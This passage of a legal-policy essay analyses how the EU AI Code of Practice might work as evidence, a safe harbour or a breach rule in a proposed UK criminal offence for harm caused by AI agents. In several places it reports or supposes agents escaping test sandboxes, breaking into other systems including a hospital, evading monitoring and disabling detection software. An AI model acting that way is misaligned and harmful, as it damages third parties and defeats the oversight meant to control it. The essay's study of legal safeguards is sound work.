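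In July 2025 xAI announced that it supported AI safety and would sign the Code's safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Code and the AI Act "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Commission still listed xAI as a partial signatory in September 2026.

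Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected that it created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). Meta also shared European businesses' concerns about over-reach, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Meta has since signed a different EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. That code covers measures such as marking AI-generated images so that software can detect them. More than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Meta's signature shows that it does not reject every voluntary EU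 code, but is not evidence of how it manages the risks of its most capable models.

### How the Commission treats each group

The Commission explained the consequences of signing in guidelines that it published with the Code in July 2025.

| The developer's position | How it shows compliance | What supervision it can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code and follows it | By adhering to the Code | The Commission concentrates on whether it keeps to the Code |
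| Signed some chapters | By adhering to those chapters, and by its own means for the rest | The lighter treatment applies only to the chapters it signed |
| Did not sign | By reporting its own measures and explaining how they meet the Act's requirements | It may receive more requests for information and for access to test its models |

For a company that does not follow the Code, the European Commission (2025) suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It expects to ask such companies more questions because it will know less about how they work. The questions could continue throughout a model's life, including when the company modifies the model.

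Under the guidelines, the Commission may treat commitments that a company has implemented in line with the Code as a reason to lower a fine. The guidelines do not mention raising a fine because a company broke a commitment, though the Act does not rule that out.

The Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time to put in place. If a company did not implement everything immediately after signing, the AI Office would assume that it was acting in good faith and would work with it. This statement concerns enforcement by the AI Office and would not bind a criminal court.

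So far, cooperation seems to have mattered at least as much as signing. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and keeps its formal powers in reserve. Euractiv reports that when the Commission sent its first formal requests in August 2026, it left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Only 21 companies were on the full list of signatories in September, so many of the recipients had presumably not signed the copyright chapter.

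Developers that sign the Code still face difficult questions from the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the whole Code, but after their agents broke into other companies' systems, the Commission asked each company how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the company had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

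### A signatory that followed the Code

Suppose a developer is on trial under an offence like Slabe's because its AI agent escaped during testing and wiped a hospital's appointment records. If the developer followed the Code, it can show the jury that it met a published standard that the Commission judged adequate. It can also produce its framework and any model reports it sent to the AI Office. Documents from before the accident are more persuasive than an explanation the company's lawyers prepared afterwards.

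Signing adds almost nothing to this defence, because a developer that took the same measures without signing would have the same evidence about its precautions. A developer that signed but took none of the measures could show only that it had made a promise and not kept it.

The jury might also ask whether anyone had checked the documents. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and the computing power used in training. Until it can, the AI Office's lack of objection is weak evidence that a developer's precautions worked.

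A document can also match the Code's headings without describing good precautions. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework drawn mainly from the Safety and Security chapter, but warned that it did not believe the sample was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. METR also said the sample might not fully comply with the Code, so the warning does not show that the Code itself is inadequate. But a developer that filled in such a template would still have to prove that its precautions were good enough for its own model.

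### A signatory that fell short

Suppose instead that the developer signed the Code, but its executives refused the safety team's request for computing time to test the agent. Measure 8.2 requires signatories to provide appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, to the people responsible for managing risk. If the developer claimed that the extra testing was unnecessary or impractical, the prosecution could cite its signature in response.

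The signature would be evidence on two points:

- **Knowledge.** Someone senior enough to bind the company had agreed to a text that names this precaution, so the company could hardly claim that nobody in charge had thought of it.
- **Feasibility.** A company does not normally promise something that it thinks it cannot do.

A signature is more useful as evidence that a company could do what the Code recommends than as evidence that it knew about the Code. Anyone can read the Code, so signing it does not give a company special knowledge. Lord Mance made a similar point about the knitting companies in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*. Kaplan's statement that Meta had carefully reviewed the Code would show Meta's knowledge of it about as well as a signature would. But only a signatory has indicated that it could follow the recommendations.

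OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* described signing as reinforcing many safety measures the company had already pioneered. A company that says this would find it hard to argue later that those measures were impractical.

A signature should also be easier to put before an English court than the Code alone, because the prosecution would rely on the defendant's own conduct rather than the opinions of the Code's makers.

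The developer could still defend itself in several ways. The measure calls only for "appropriate" resources, so the developer could try to prove that the team already had enough. It could also argue that the extra tests would not have revealed the fault, or that it had signed with reservations. Google, for example, signed while warning that some provisions might harm Europe's competitiveness in AI, according to CADE's *Google to sign EU’s AI Code of Practice*. And if the model was already on the market before 2 August 2025, the developer has until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

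A shortfall also has to be relevant to the harm. If the developer had been late with an unrelated report to the AI Office, that would be little evidence of how the agent escaped. Withdrawing from the Code shortly before the accident would not help the developer much, because withdrawal ends the promise but does not change what the company knew or could do when it signed.

### A developer that refused

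Refusing to sign is not in itself a fault, because the Code is voluntary and the AI Act allows other ways to comply. A company might refuse because it objects to the copyright chapter, which has nothing to do with agents escaping, or because it believes its own methods are safer. If jurors could convict a company for refusing, the criminal law would make a voluntary code compulsory. A judge should therefore tell jurors to consider the company's precautions and not its refusal to sign.

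The Code can still be used against a company that refused to sign. If its competitors carry out a measure, the measure is probably practicable, much as other tugs' radio receivers counted against the owners of the *Hooper*. The Commission reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed and are implementing the Code. A prosecutor would need more than the list of signatures, however, because a company's intention to carry out a measure does not prove that the measure works. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies do with the measures in the safety chapter. That kind of comparison is better evidence, especially if it covers companies' practices and not just their published policies.

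Some of the Code's measures do not depend on AI companies' practice. According to the European Commission's October 2026 report on risk responsibilities, the measures on responsibilities, resources and risk culture reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. A developer that let the same executive run a product and check its risks could not easily argue that separating the two jobs was an untested idea.

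Meta's objection that the Code goes beyond the AI Act would be a good answer to the Commission, which can fine a company only for breaking the Act. It would be a weaker answer in a criminal trial for failing to take reasonable precautions, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the Act does not require it.

In a trial about harm from an AI agent, xAI would be in much the same position as a full signatory. It signed the only chapter that deals with preventing such harm and rejected the others, so the choice looks deliberate. Its objections to the copyright chapter would be irrelevant.

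### Could signing become a legal risk?

If a broken promise is evidence against a company, a cautious company may decide not to make the promise. Suppose two developers have identical safeguards, but one signed the Code and the other refused. If both have similar accidents and prosecutors can use only the signatory's promise as evidence, the law leaves the company that volunteered worse off.

The companies' behaviour so far does not show how serious this problem is. The largest developers mostly signed, but no criminal offence of the kind Slabe proposes was in force, so they were not weighing this risk. Eight small firms dropped off the list in 2026, but that could have many explanations.

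Refusing to sign would not be safe either. A developer that rejected the best-known standard would still have to persuade the jury that its alternative was sound. It would probably also create written evidence, because the gap analysis that the Commission suggests would record which of the Code's measures the company had considered and left out. The analysis could help a company that had good reasons for its choices, but for one that didn't, it could be as damaging as a signature.

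A statute could reduce the problem further by giving the Code the same weight for every developer. Employers don't sign HSE's legionella code, but section 17 of the health and safety Act applies to every employer whose duty the code covers, including one that thinks the code is excessive. An AI statute could likewise require a jury to consider the Code whether or not the developer had signed it. The prosecution would then have less need to rely on a signature, and a company would gain very little by refusing to sign.

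Treating all developers equally, whether or not they signed, would work, but criminal courts would then judge some companies by a voluntary text they had rejected. The EU also recently gave up its own power to give codes general validity. The experts who wrote the safety chapter had only a few large developers in mind, so equal treatment could be unfair to smaller firms. An equivalence route like the one in section 17 would meet part of this objection.

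Giving the Code the same weight whether or not a developer signed it would not make signatures inadmissible. Parliament could provide that signing is not an admission, much as the safety chapter does for incident reports. Banning any mention of signatures would go too far, since it could let executives deny knowing about a precaution they had personally agreed to. It would be better to let the jury use a signature as evidence of what the company knew and could do, but not as the measure of what was reasonable.

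### Public claims and companies' own frameworks

Some companies also state publicly that they follow the Code. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published in July 2026, says the company "contributed to and endorsed" it. It also says that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published that May, explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements that include the Code. The endorsement adds little to a signature, but the statement about the framework is more useful to a prosecutor because it leads to a document with details.

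OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires, and also serves as the framework that California law requires. Some of its statements are specific, such as "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means that models run in an isolated environment with limited outgoing connections. If a company with such a policy let an agent run with an open internet connection and the agent escaped, the policy would be strong evidence that the company knew of the precaution and could take it. The company might reply that the policy addressed a different risk, since OpenAI lists this measure under insider threats.

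Other passages promise much less. OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from external experts, so failing to do so would not break the framework. It also admits that it is at an early stage in working out how to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. This is honest, and it would be unfortunate if the threat of prosecution encouraged companies to leave such admissions out.

The framework also makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code and OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law. If prosecutors charged the American company, it might argue that it had not itself promised to follow the Code. That argument may fail because the framework applies to both companies, but an AI offence should specify which company in a group is responsible for a model.

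OpenAI promises to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it is not following the Code. At trial, finding a weakness and fixing it promptly would be good evidence of due diligence, but if the company left the weakness unrepaired for months, the plan would prove that it knew about it.

A company's framework can also set a higher standard than the law. OpenAI (2026) says that its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A jury could treat these practices as evidence of what is feasible for OpenAI. But if it treated them as the legal minimum for OpenAI, the company could reduce its risk of conviction by lowering its standards, and a competitor that had never set any would face an easier test.

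## Could the EU Code settle a reasonable procedures defence in a criminal trial?

A safe harbour is the only rule British law already attaches to codes that could settle the defence, and it could do so only for a developer that had followed the EU Code completely. A developer with even one gap in its compliance would still have to persuade the jury that its procedures were reasonable. A new clause could give the Code more effect, but parts of the Code are too vague for a jury to apply.

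### The hospital case

Suppose Parliament has enacted the offence that Slabe proposes, and a British company is testing an AI agent in an isolated environment. On a Saturday morning the agent gets out onto the internet. Detection software raises an alert within minutes, but nobody on the security team works at weekends. On Sunday night the agent breaks into a hospital's network to use its computing power. The hospital's computers stop working, and staff cancel four days of operations.

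The developer had followed almost all of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It had tested the model, brought in outside evaluators and written a detailed framework. But it missed a measure on incident response. Under Appendix 4.5 of the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, signatories use a security team to monitor alerts and deal with breaches "in a timely and effective manner". The developer relied instead on an automatic switch meant to disconnect any agent that set off an alert. The switch had worked in every drill but failed that Saturday.

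Real incidents have come close to this. According to Slabe, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions that nobody had noticed.

The prosecution can easily prove that the agent did the damage and that the company developed and deployed it. The company then has to prove that it took reasonable precautions, so the case becomes what Slabe calls "a trial of the safeguards".

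### Three rules that leave the decision to the jury

Without a special rule, the Code would be ordinary evidence, like the official guidance on the fraud offence in the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. In the hospital case, the developer would call an expert to present the Code as a record of good practice and explain to the jury which measures the developer had followed. The prosecution would then ask about the measure the developer had missed.

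Guidance without special status can still influence prosecutors. The barristers' chambers 2BR reports that the Serious Fraud Office and the Crown Prosecution Service consider the government's fraud guidance when they decide whether to charge and when they present cases. There is no equivalent guidance for AI, so a developer could not tell in advance whether prosecutors would look at the EU Code.

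Under the Highway Code formula, in section 38(7) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, either side could rely on a failure to follow the Code as tending to prove or disprove liability. The prosecution could therefore tell the jury about the missing weekend cover without having to argue that the Code was admissible. The formula does not mention compliance, so the developer would still need an expert to give evidence of the measures it had met. The formula would also help the prosecution less than in a driving case, because the developer already bears the burden of proving its defence.

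Under the money-laundering rule, in section 330(8) of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the court would have to consider whether the developer had followed the Code. The judge would presumably direct the jury to consider both the measure the developer missed and those it met, which is fairer to a company with a mixed record. But the section refers only to whether a person "followed" the guidance, so the jury would have to decide how much credit to give for following most of it.

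The rule covers only approved guidance, so an AI Act would have to give a British minister or regulator the Treasury's role.

Under any of these rules, if the jurors cannot decide whether the switch was a sensible substitute for a security team, the developer has not proved its defence and the jurors must convict.

### Why section 17 would do almost nothing

Copying section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* word for word into an AI Act would hardly change a criminal trial, although it looks like the strongest clause for the prosecution because a breach of an approved code can count as proof.

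When a defendant has failed to follow a relevant provision of the code, section 17 requires the court to take as proved "any matter which it is necessary for the prosecution to prove" and to which the provision is relevant. In the hospital case, the prosecution must prove that the agent caused harm above the threshold and that the company developed and deployed it. The lack of weekend cover bears on whether the precautions were reasonable, not on either of these matters. The prosecution does not have to prove anything about reasonableness, so section 17 does not apply.

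Section 17 matters in workplaces because the prosecution must prove a breach of some duties, such as the duty to make a suitable risk assessment. Slabe's offence has no such duties.

The copied section would have two small effects. It would make the Code admissible, and it might help the prosecution if the developer denied that the agent was its own. Under Appendix 4.2, signatories keep a secure register of every device and location that stores a copy of an unreleased model. If the developer had kept no register and nobody could trace the model that attacked the hospital, a court might treat that failure as relevant to whose model it was.

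Parliament could instead make section 17 work by changing the offence. If the prosecution had to prove that the company did not take reasonable precautions, the missed measure would count as proof that it had not, unless the company showed that it had met the duty in another way. A company that had followed the Code could be convicted only if the jury was sure that its precautions were unreasonable. But Slabe wants the burden on the company because the company has the evidence, and this version would put the burden back on the prosecution whenever the company had followed the Code.

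### A safe harbour with one measure missing

The safe harbour in section 49 of the Online Safety Act covers providers of regulated user-to-user and search services. A provider counts as complying with a duty if it takes all the relevant measures that a code recommends for that duty. If an AI Act had the same rule, a developer with a security team on duty all weekend would win even if every juror thought its precautions were poor. The developer in the hospital case missed a relevant measure, so it would have to prove its defence in the ordinary way.

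However, the EU Code has its own equivalence route. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory that departs from a listed security measure must use an alternative that achieves the same objective, which here is a "timely and effective response to malicious activity". The developer would argue that the automatic switch achieved this objective and that it had therefore followed the Code. The jury would have to decide whether the switch was as good as a person on call, which is the kind of question a safe harbour is meant to spare courts.

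### Two clauses that would work

A clause will have a real effect on this trial only if it applies to what the developer must prove. It could make a breach of the Code count against the defence, or compliance count in its favour.

A breach rule might read:

> If the prosecution proves that the developer did not follow a provision of the approved code that was relevant to preventing the harm, the court must find that the developer did not take reasonable precautions. This does not apply if the developer proves that it took another measure that was likely to protect people at least as well.

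The equivalence route in this rule requires the developer to match the protection that the code's provision would have given. It is narrower than the route in section 17, which lets an employer show that it met the legal duty in another way. The developer already has to prove that its precautions were reasonable, so the breach rule would change nothing if that proof were enough to satisfy it.

In the hospital case, the company would have to prove that the switch was likely to work as well as a security team. It could rely on the drills, and since it need only show likelihood, the jury should not treat the failure on the day as conclusive. But a person on call can respond when a machine fails, so the company would probably lose. It could not argue that weekend cover was too expensive for a firm of its size. This is harsh, so the rule should apply only to provisions that nearly every developer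 ought to follow.

A compliance rule might read:

> If the developer proves that it followed every provision of the approved code relevant to preventing the harm, or took other measures likely to protect people at least as well, the court must assume that it took reasonable precautions unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that it did not.

Parliament has used similar wording before. Section 118 of the Terrorism Act 2000 applies to certain offences where the Act gives a defendant a defence "to prove". If the defendant produces enough evidence to raise the issue, the court must assume that the defence succeeds unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt. The Court of Appeal has considered one of these offences in a case where the defendant had videos on making explosive devices and claimed a reasonable excuse. Section 201 of the Online Safety Act uses the same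 formula for defences to that Act's offences about requests for information.

Those sections help any defendant who raises some evidence of a defence. The compliance rule would be stricter, because the developer would first have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had followed the code. If some evidence of compliance were enough, a developer might qualify with a written policy and a manager's sworn statement that staff had followed it. The developer keeps the records, so it is fair to expect it to prove what it did.

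Unlike a safe harbour, the compliance rule would let the prosecution win against a company that had fully complied with the code. If the company's own tests had shown that agents could switch off the detection software, the prosecution could use those results to prove that following the code was not enough.

### What a 40% chance means under each rule

Suppose that, after hearing all the evidence, the jury thinks it 40% likely that the developer's precautions were reasonable. The developer loses if it bears the legal burden. If it bears only an evidential burden and there is enough evidence to raise the defence, it wins, because a 60% likelihood that the precautions were unreasonable is far too low for the jury to be sure.

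The table adds the two new clauses and a safe harbour. The last two rows concern a developer that had a security team on duty and followed the rest of the Code.

| Rule and developer | Jury is sure that the precautions were unreasonable | Jury thinks it 40% likely that they were reasonable | Jury thinks it 70% likely that they were reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal burden on the developer, no rule about the Code | Conviction | Conviction | Acquittal |
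| Breach rule, measure missed and no equivalent proved | Conviction | Conviction | Conviction |
| Compliance rule, Code followed | Conviction | Acquittal | Acquittal |
| Safe harbour, Code followed | Acquittal | Acquittal | Acquittal |

Judges do not ask juries for such percentages, and twelve jurors would rarely share a single estimate, but the figures show which cases each rule affects. Because experts on AI safety often disagree, many juries could be unsure whether the procedures were reasonable, and the burden of proof would then decide the verdict.

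This is also the main objection to the compliance rule. A company could be acquitted even though the jury thought its precautions were probably poor. That is normal in criminal law when the prosecution bears the burden of proof, but here the company would be acquitted because it had followed a particular document, so the document has to be good enough to justify that result. The breach rule raises the opposite concern, about the presumption of innocence, which the section on health and safety codes covers.

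### How precise are the Code's measures?

A jury can apply either new rule only if it can tell whether the developer followed the Code. Some of the security measures make this easy. Signatories check who has access to a model's parameters at least every six months, and they keep guest networks separate from the work network. The Code also requires companies to plan for outside attackers without state backing, which it describes as a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million.

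The measure in the hospital case is less clear. "Timely" does not mean a fixed number of hours, so a developer whose engineers were on call by phone could claim to have complied. Measure 6.2 also lets companies introduce security measures in stages as their models become more capable, so the developer could argue that it did not yet need weekend cover.

The safety measures are even vaguer. Measure 5.1 describes safeguards as "appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best at the time. A jury applying that definition would need much the same expert evidence as it would without the Code.

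Specialists at METR also had to interpret some of the Code's requirements themselves, and they marked where they did so in their sample framework. A company could reasonably interpret those requirements differently, and a criminal court should be slow to convict it for that.

### How much does each developer decide for itself?

Each company sets its own risk tiers, but the Code requires at least one to be above the model's current level. Under Measure 6.1, the company also sets its own security goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to withstand.

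Suppose the developer had set its highest tier at agents that could disable a national power grid. An agent that could disable one hospital might fall below that tier, and the developer could argue that it had followed its framework. Under a compliance rule, the jury would then have to presume that the precautions were reasonable because the developer had met a standard it wrote itself.

A British AI Act could avoid this problem by letting a regulator approve only part of the Code, as HSE can with other bodies' codes. The regulator could approve the measures on access checks, alerts and incident reports, and leave out those that let a company set its own limits. The provisions it did not approve would remain ordinary evidence.

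The flexible provisions would still produce useful records. Under Measure 10.1, companies record their key decisions on systemic risk and why they relied on a particular method, so that they can show the AI Office how they followed the chapter. In a criminal trial, these records could show whether the developer had weighed the switch against a security team before choosing it or had only wanted to save money.

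### Do the Code's risks match the harm?

The Code deals with systemic risks, which it describes as specific to the most advanced capabilities and as having a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. A four-day shutdown at one British hospital could easily meet the harm threshold in a criminal statute without fitting that description. So the developer might have correctly judged the systemic risk acceptable and still done too little to protect the hospital.

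The chapter overlaps to some extent with Slabe's offence. Two of the four risks that every signatory must consider are loss of control over a model and large-scale cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. An agent that escapes from a test and attacks a network raises both concerns. But the offence could also cover harm from a less advanced model, such as a medical chatbot that recommends a fatal dose, and the chapter does not apply to developers of such models.

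The security measures also have a narrower purpose, since Commitment 6 is meant to prevent unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft of the model. The developer could argue that the measure it missed was meant to stop someone stealing the model, and so was not relevant to protecting a hospital from the model. The prosecution would have a good reply, because the Code's definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by AI models themselves. Still, a judge would have to settle the point before applying the breach rule.

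Commitment 6 also exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft, since a thief would gain little. But a weaker agent can still damage a hospital, and its developer would not have needed a security team under this exemption.

Finally, the chapter covers models, while Slabe's offence covers AI systems. An agent is a model combined with software, tools and permissions, and any of these could cause an accident. The Code partly addresses this mismatch by requiring companies to consider the surrounding system when they assess a model, and to monitor their models in products they run themselves.

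### Who approved the Code, and for what?

The European Commission (2025) was addressing a regulatory duty enforced by fines when it told providers they could rely on the safety chapter. It was not considering what should protect a company from a criminal conviction.

The approval also came from outside the United Kingdom, and no British minister, regulator or parliamentary committee had a say. Before a British court could be required to treat the Code as proof of anything, Parliament would need to give a British body the power to approve it, and that body would need to consider whether the text suited a criminal trial.

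### How would courts in three countries receive it?

An English court would probably hear about the Code through expert witnesses. The developer could present it as a careful statement of good practice, written by independent experts and signed by most of the largest developers. The prosecution could use it to show that weekend cover was a known precaution. Neither side could ask the judge to direct the jury that the Code settled the matter.

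In Italy, the Code would not fit the special route for industry codes, because no trade association wrote it. Under the *Impregilo* ruling, a judge might still cite it as the best current practice from which the developer departed, if the departure made the crime possible. In the hospital case, a security team would have had a day and a half to respond, but if the agent had struck four minutes after the alert, the lack of a team would probably have made no difference. However, Italy's new AI offence covers high-risk systems, so it might not apply to an agent in testing.

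Good precautions are generally no defence to a corporate crime in the United States, so the Code could support a defence there only if Congress adopted something like Slabe's proposal. An expert could then present the Code to the jury as they would an engineering standard. Slabe finds some precedent for the structure of this defence in *United States v. Park* (1975). The Supreme Court upheld a senior officer's conviction for a violation by his staff, but accepted that an officer who had been powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence.

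An American jury would want to know whether companies do what the Code recommends. The comparison by Stelling and colleagues would help, but it used the Code's third draft, so a lawyer would have to check that the measure in question had not changed in the final version.

### The case for a national code

A national code could be written around the offence. It could set out the precautions that prevent an agent from damaging a hospital, such as isolating tests, limiting the agent's permissions and responding to alerts at night and at weekends. It could cover whole systems as well as models, and set simpler requirements for small developers. It could also separate rules from explanation, so that a jury would know which passages had evidential status.

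Britain has people who could write the code. The experts who led the work on the EU Code's safety chapter pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment, because it had hired leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it had no regulation to enforce. An AI Act could require a minister to publish the code, as the 2023 Act does for the Home Office's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud*. Unlike the 2023 Act, it could also state what effect the code has in court.

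A national process would give Parliament more control over the text, which matters most if a breach could lead to a conviction. It would also let people who might suffer harm, such as hospital managers, comment on the draft.

The main drawback of a separate British code is duplication. A British developer that sells its model in the EU must already satisfy the AI Act, and a second code could require different tests, reports and deadlines for the same model. The largest developers could afford this more easily than small ones. If the two codes conflicted, a company might have to choose between an EU fine and a weaker defence in a British criminal trial.

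A national code would also take time to write, and it might not be better than the EU Code. In 2019 ministers refused to suggest specific anti-bribery procedures for small businesses, saying that businesses vary too much. AI developers vary too, and a cautious government might produce another set of general principles.

### The case for reusing the EU Code

Most of the largest developers have already agreed to follow the EU Code's safety chapter. They have been writing frameworks and model reports for the AI Office, so much of the evidence for a trial would exist before any accident. A company could use the same documents to satisfy the Commission and to defend itself in court.

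The Code may also become the common reference point outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thinks it may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide. The experts who led the drafting call it "the best framework of its kind in the world", though they are judging their own work.

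CSET also describes the chapter as a "minimum standard of practice". If that is right, the Code suits a breach rule better than a compliance rule, because meeting a minimum does not show that a company did enough.

If Britain reused the EU Code, it would have to decide how to treat later versions. Under section 15 of the 1974 Act, regulations can refer to a document as revised from time to time. If a British AI Act adopted the EU Code in this way, each update in Brussels would automatically change what a British company had to prove to avoid a conviction. Under section 16, a revision to an approved code has no special effect until HSE approves it. This approach would keep control in Britain, but a developer could face one version with the Commission and an older one in a British court.

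A harmonised standard or binding EU rules could also replace the Code. A British Act that named the Code could then refer to a document that developers no longer used, just as Italian law kept naming a withdrawn safety standard. Parliament could avoid this by giving a regulator the power to approve any suitable code, or part of one, instead of naming the Code in the Act.
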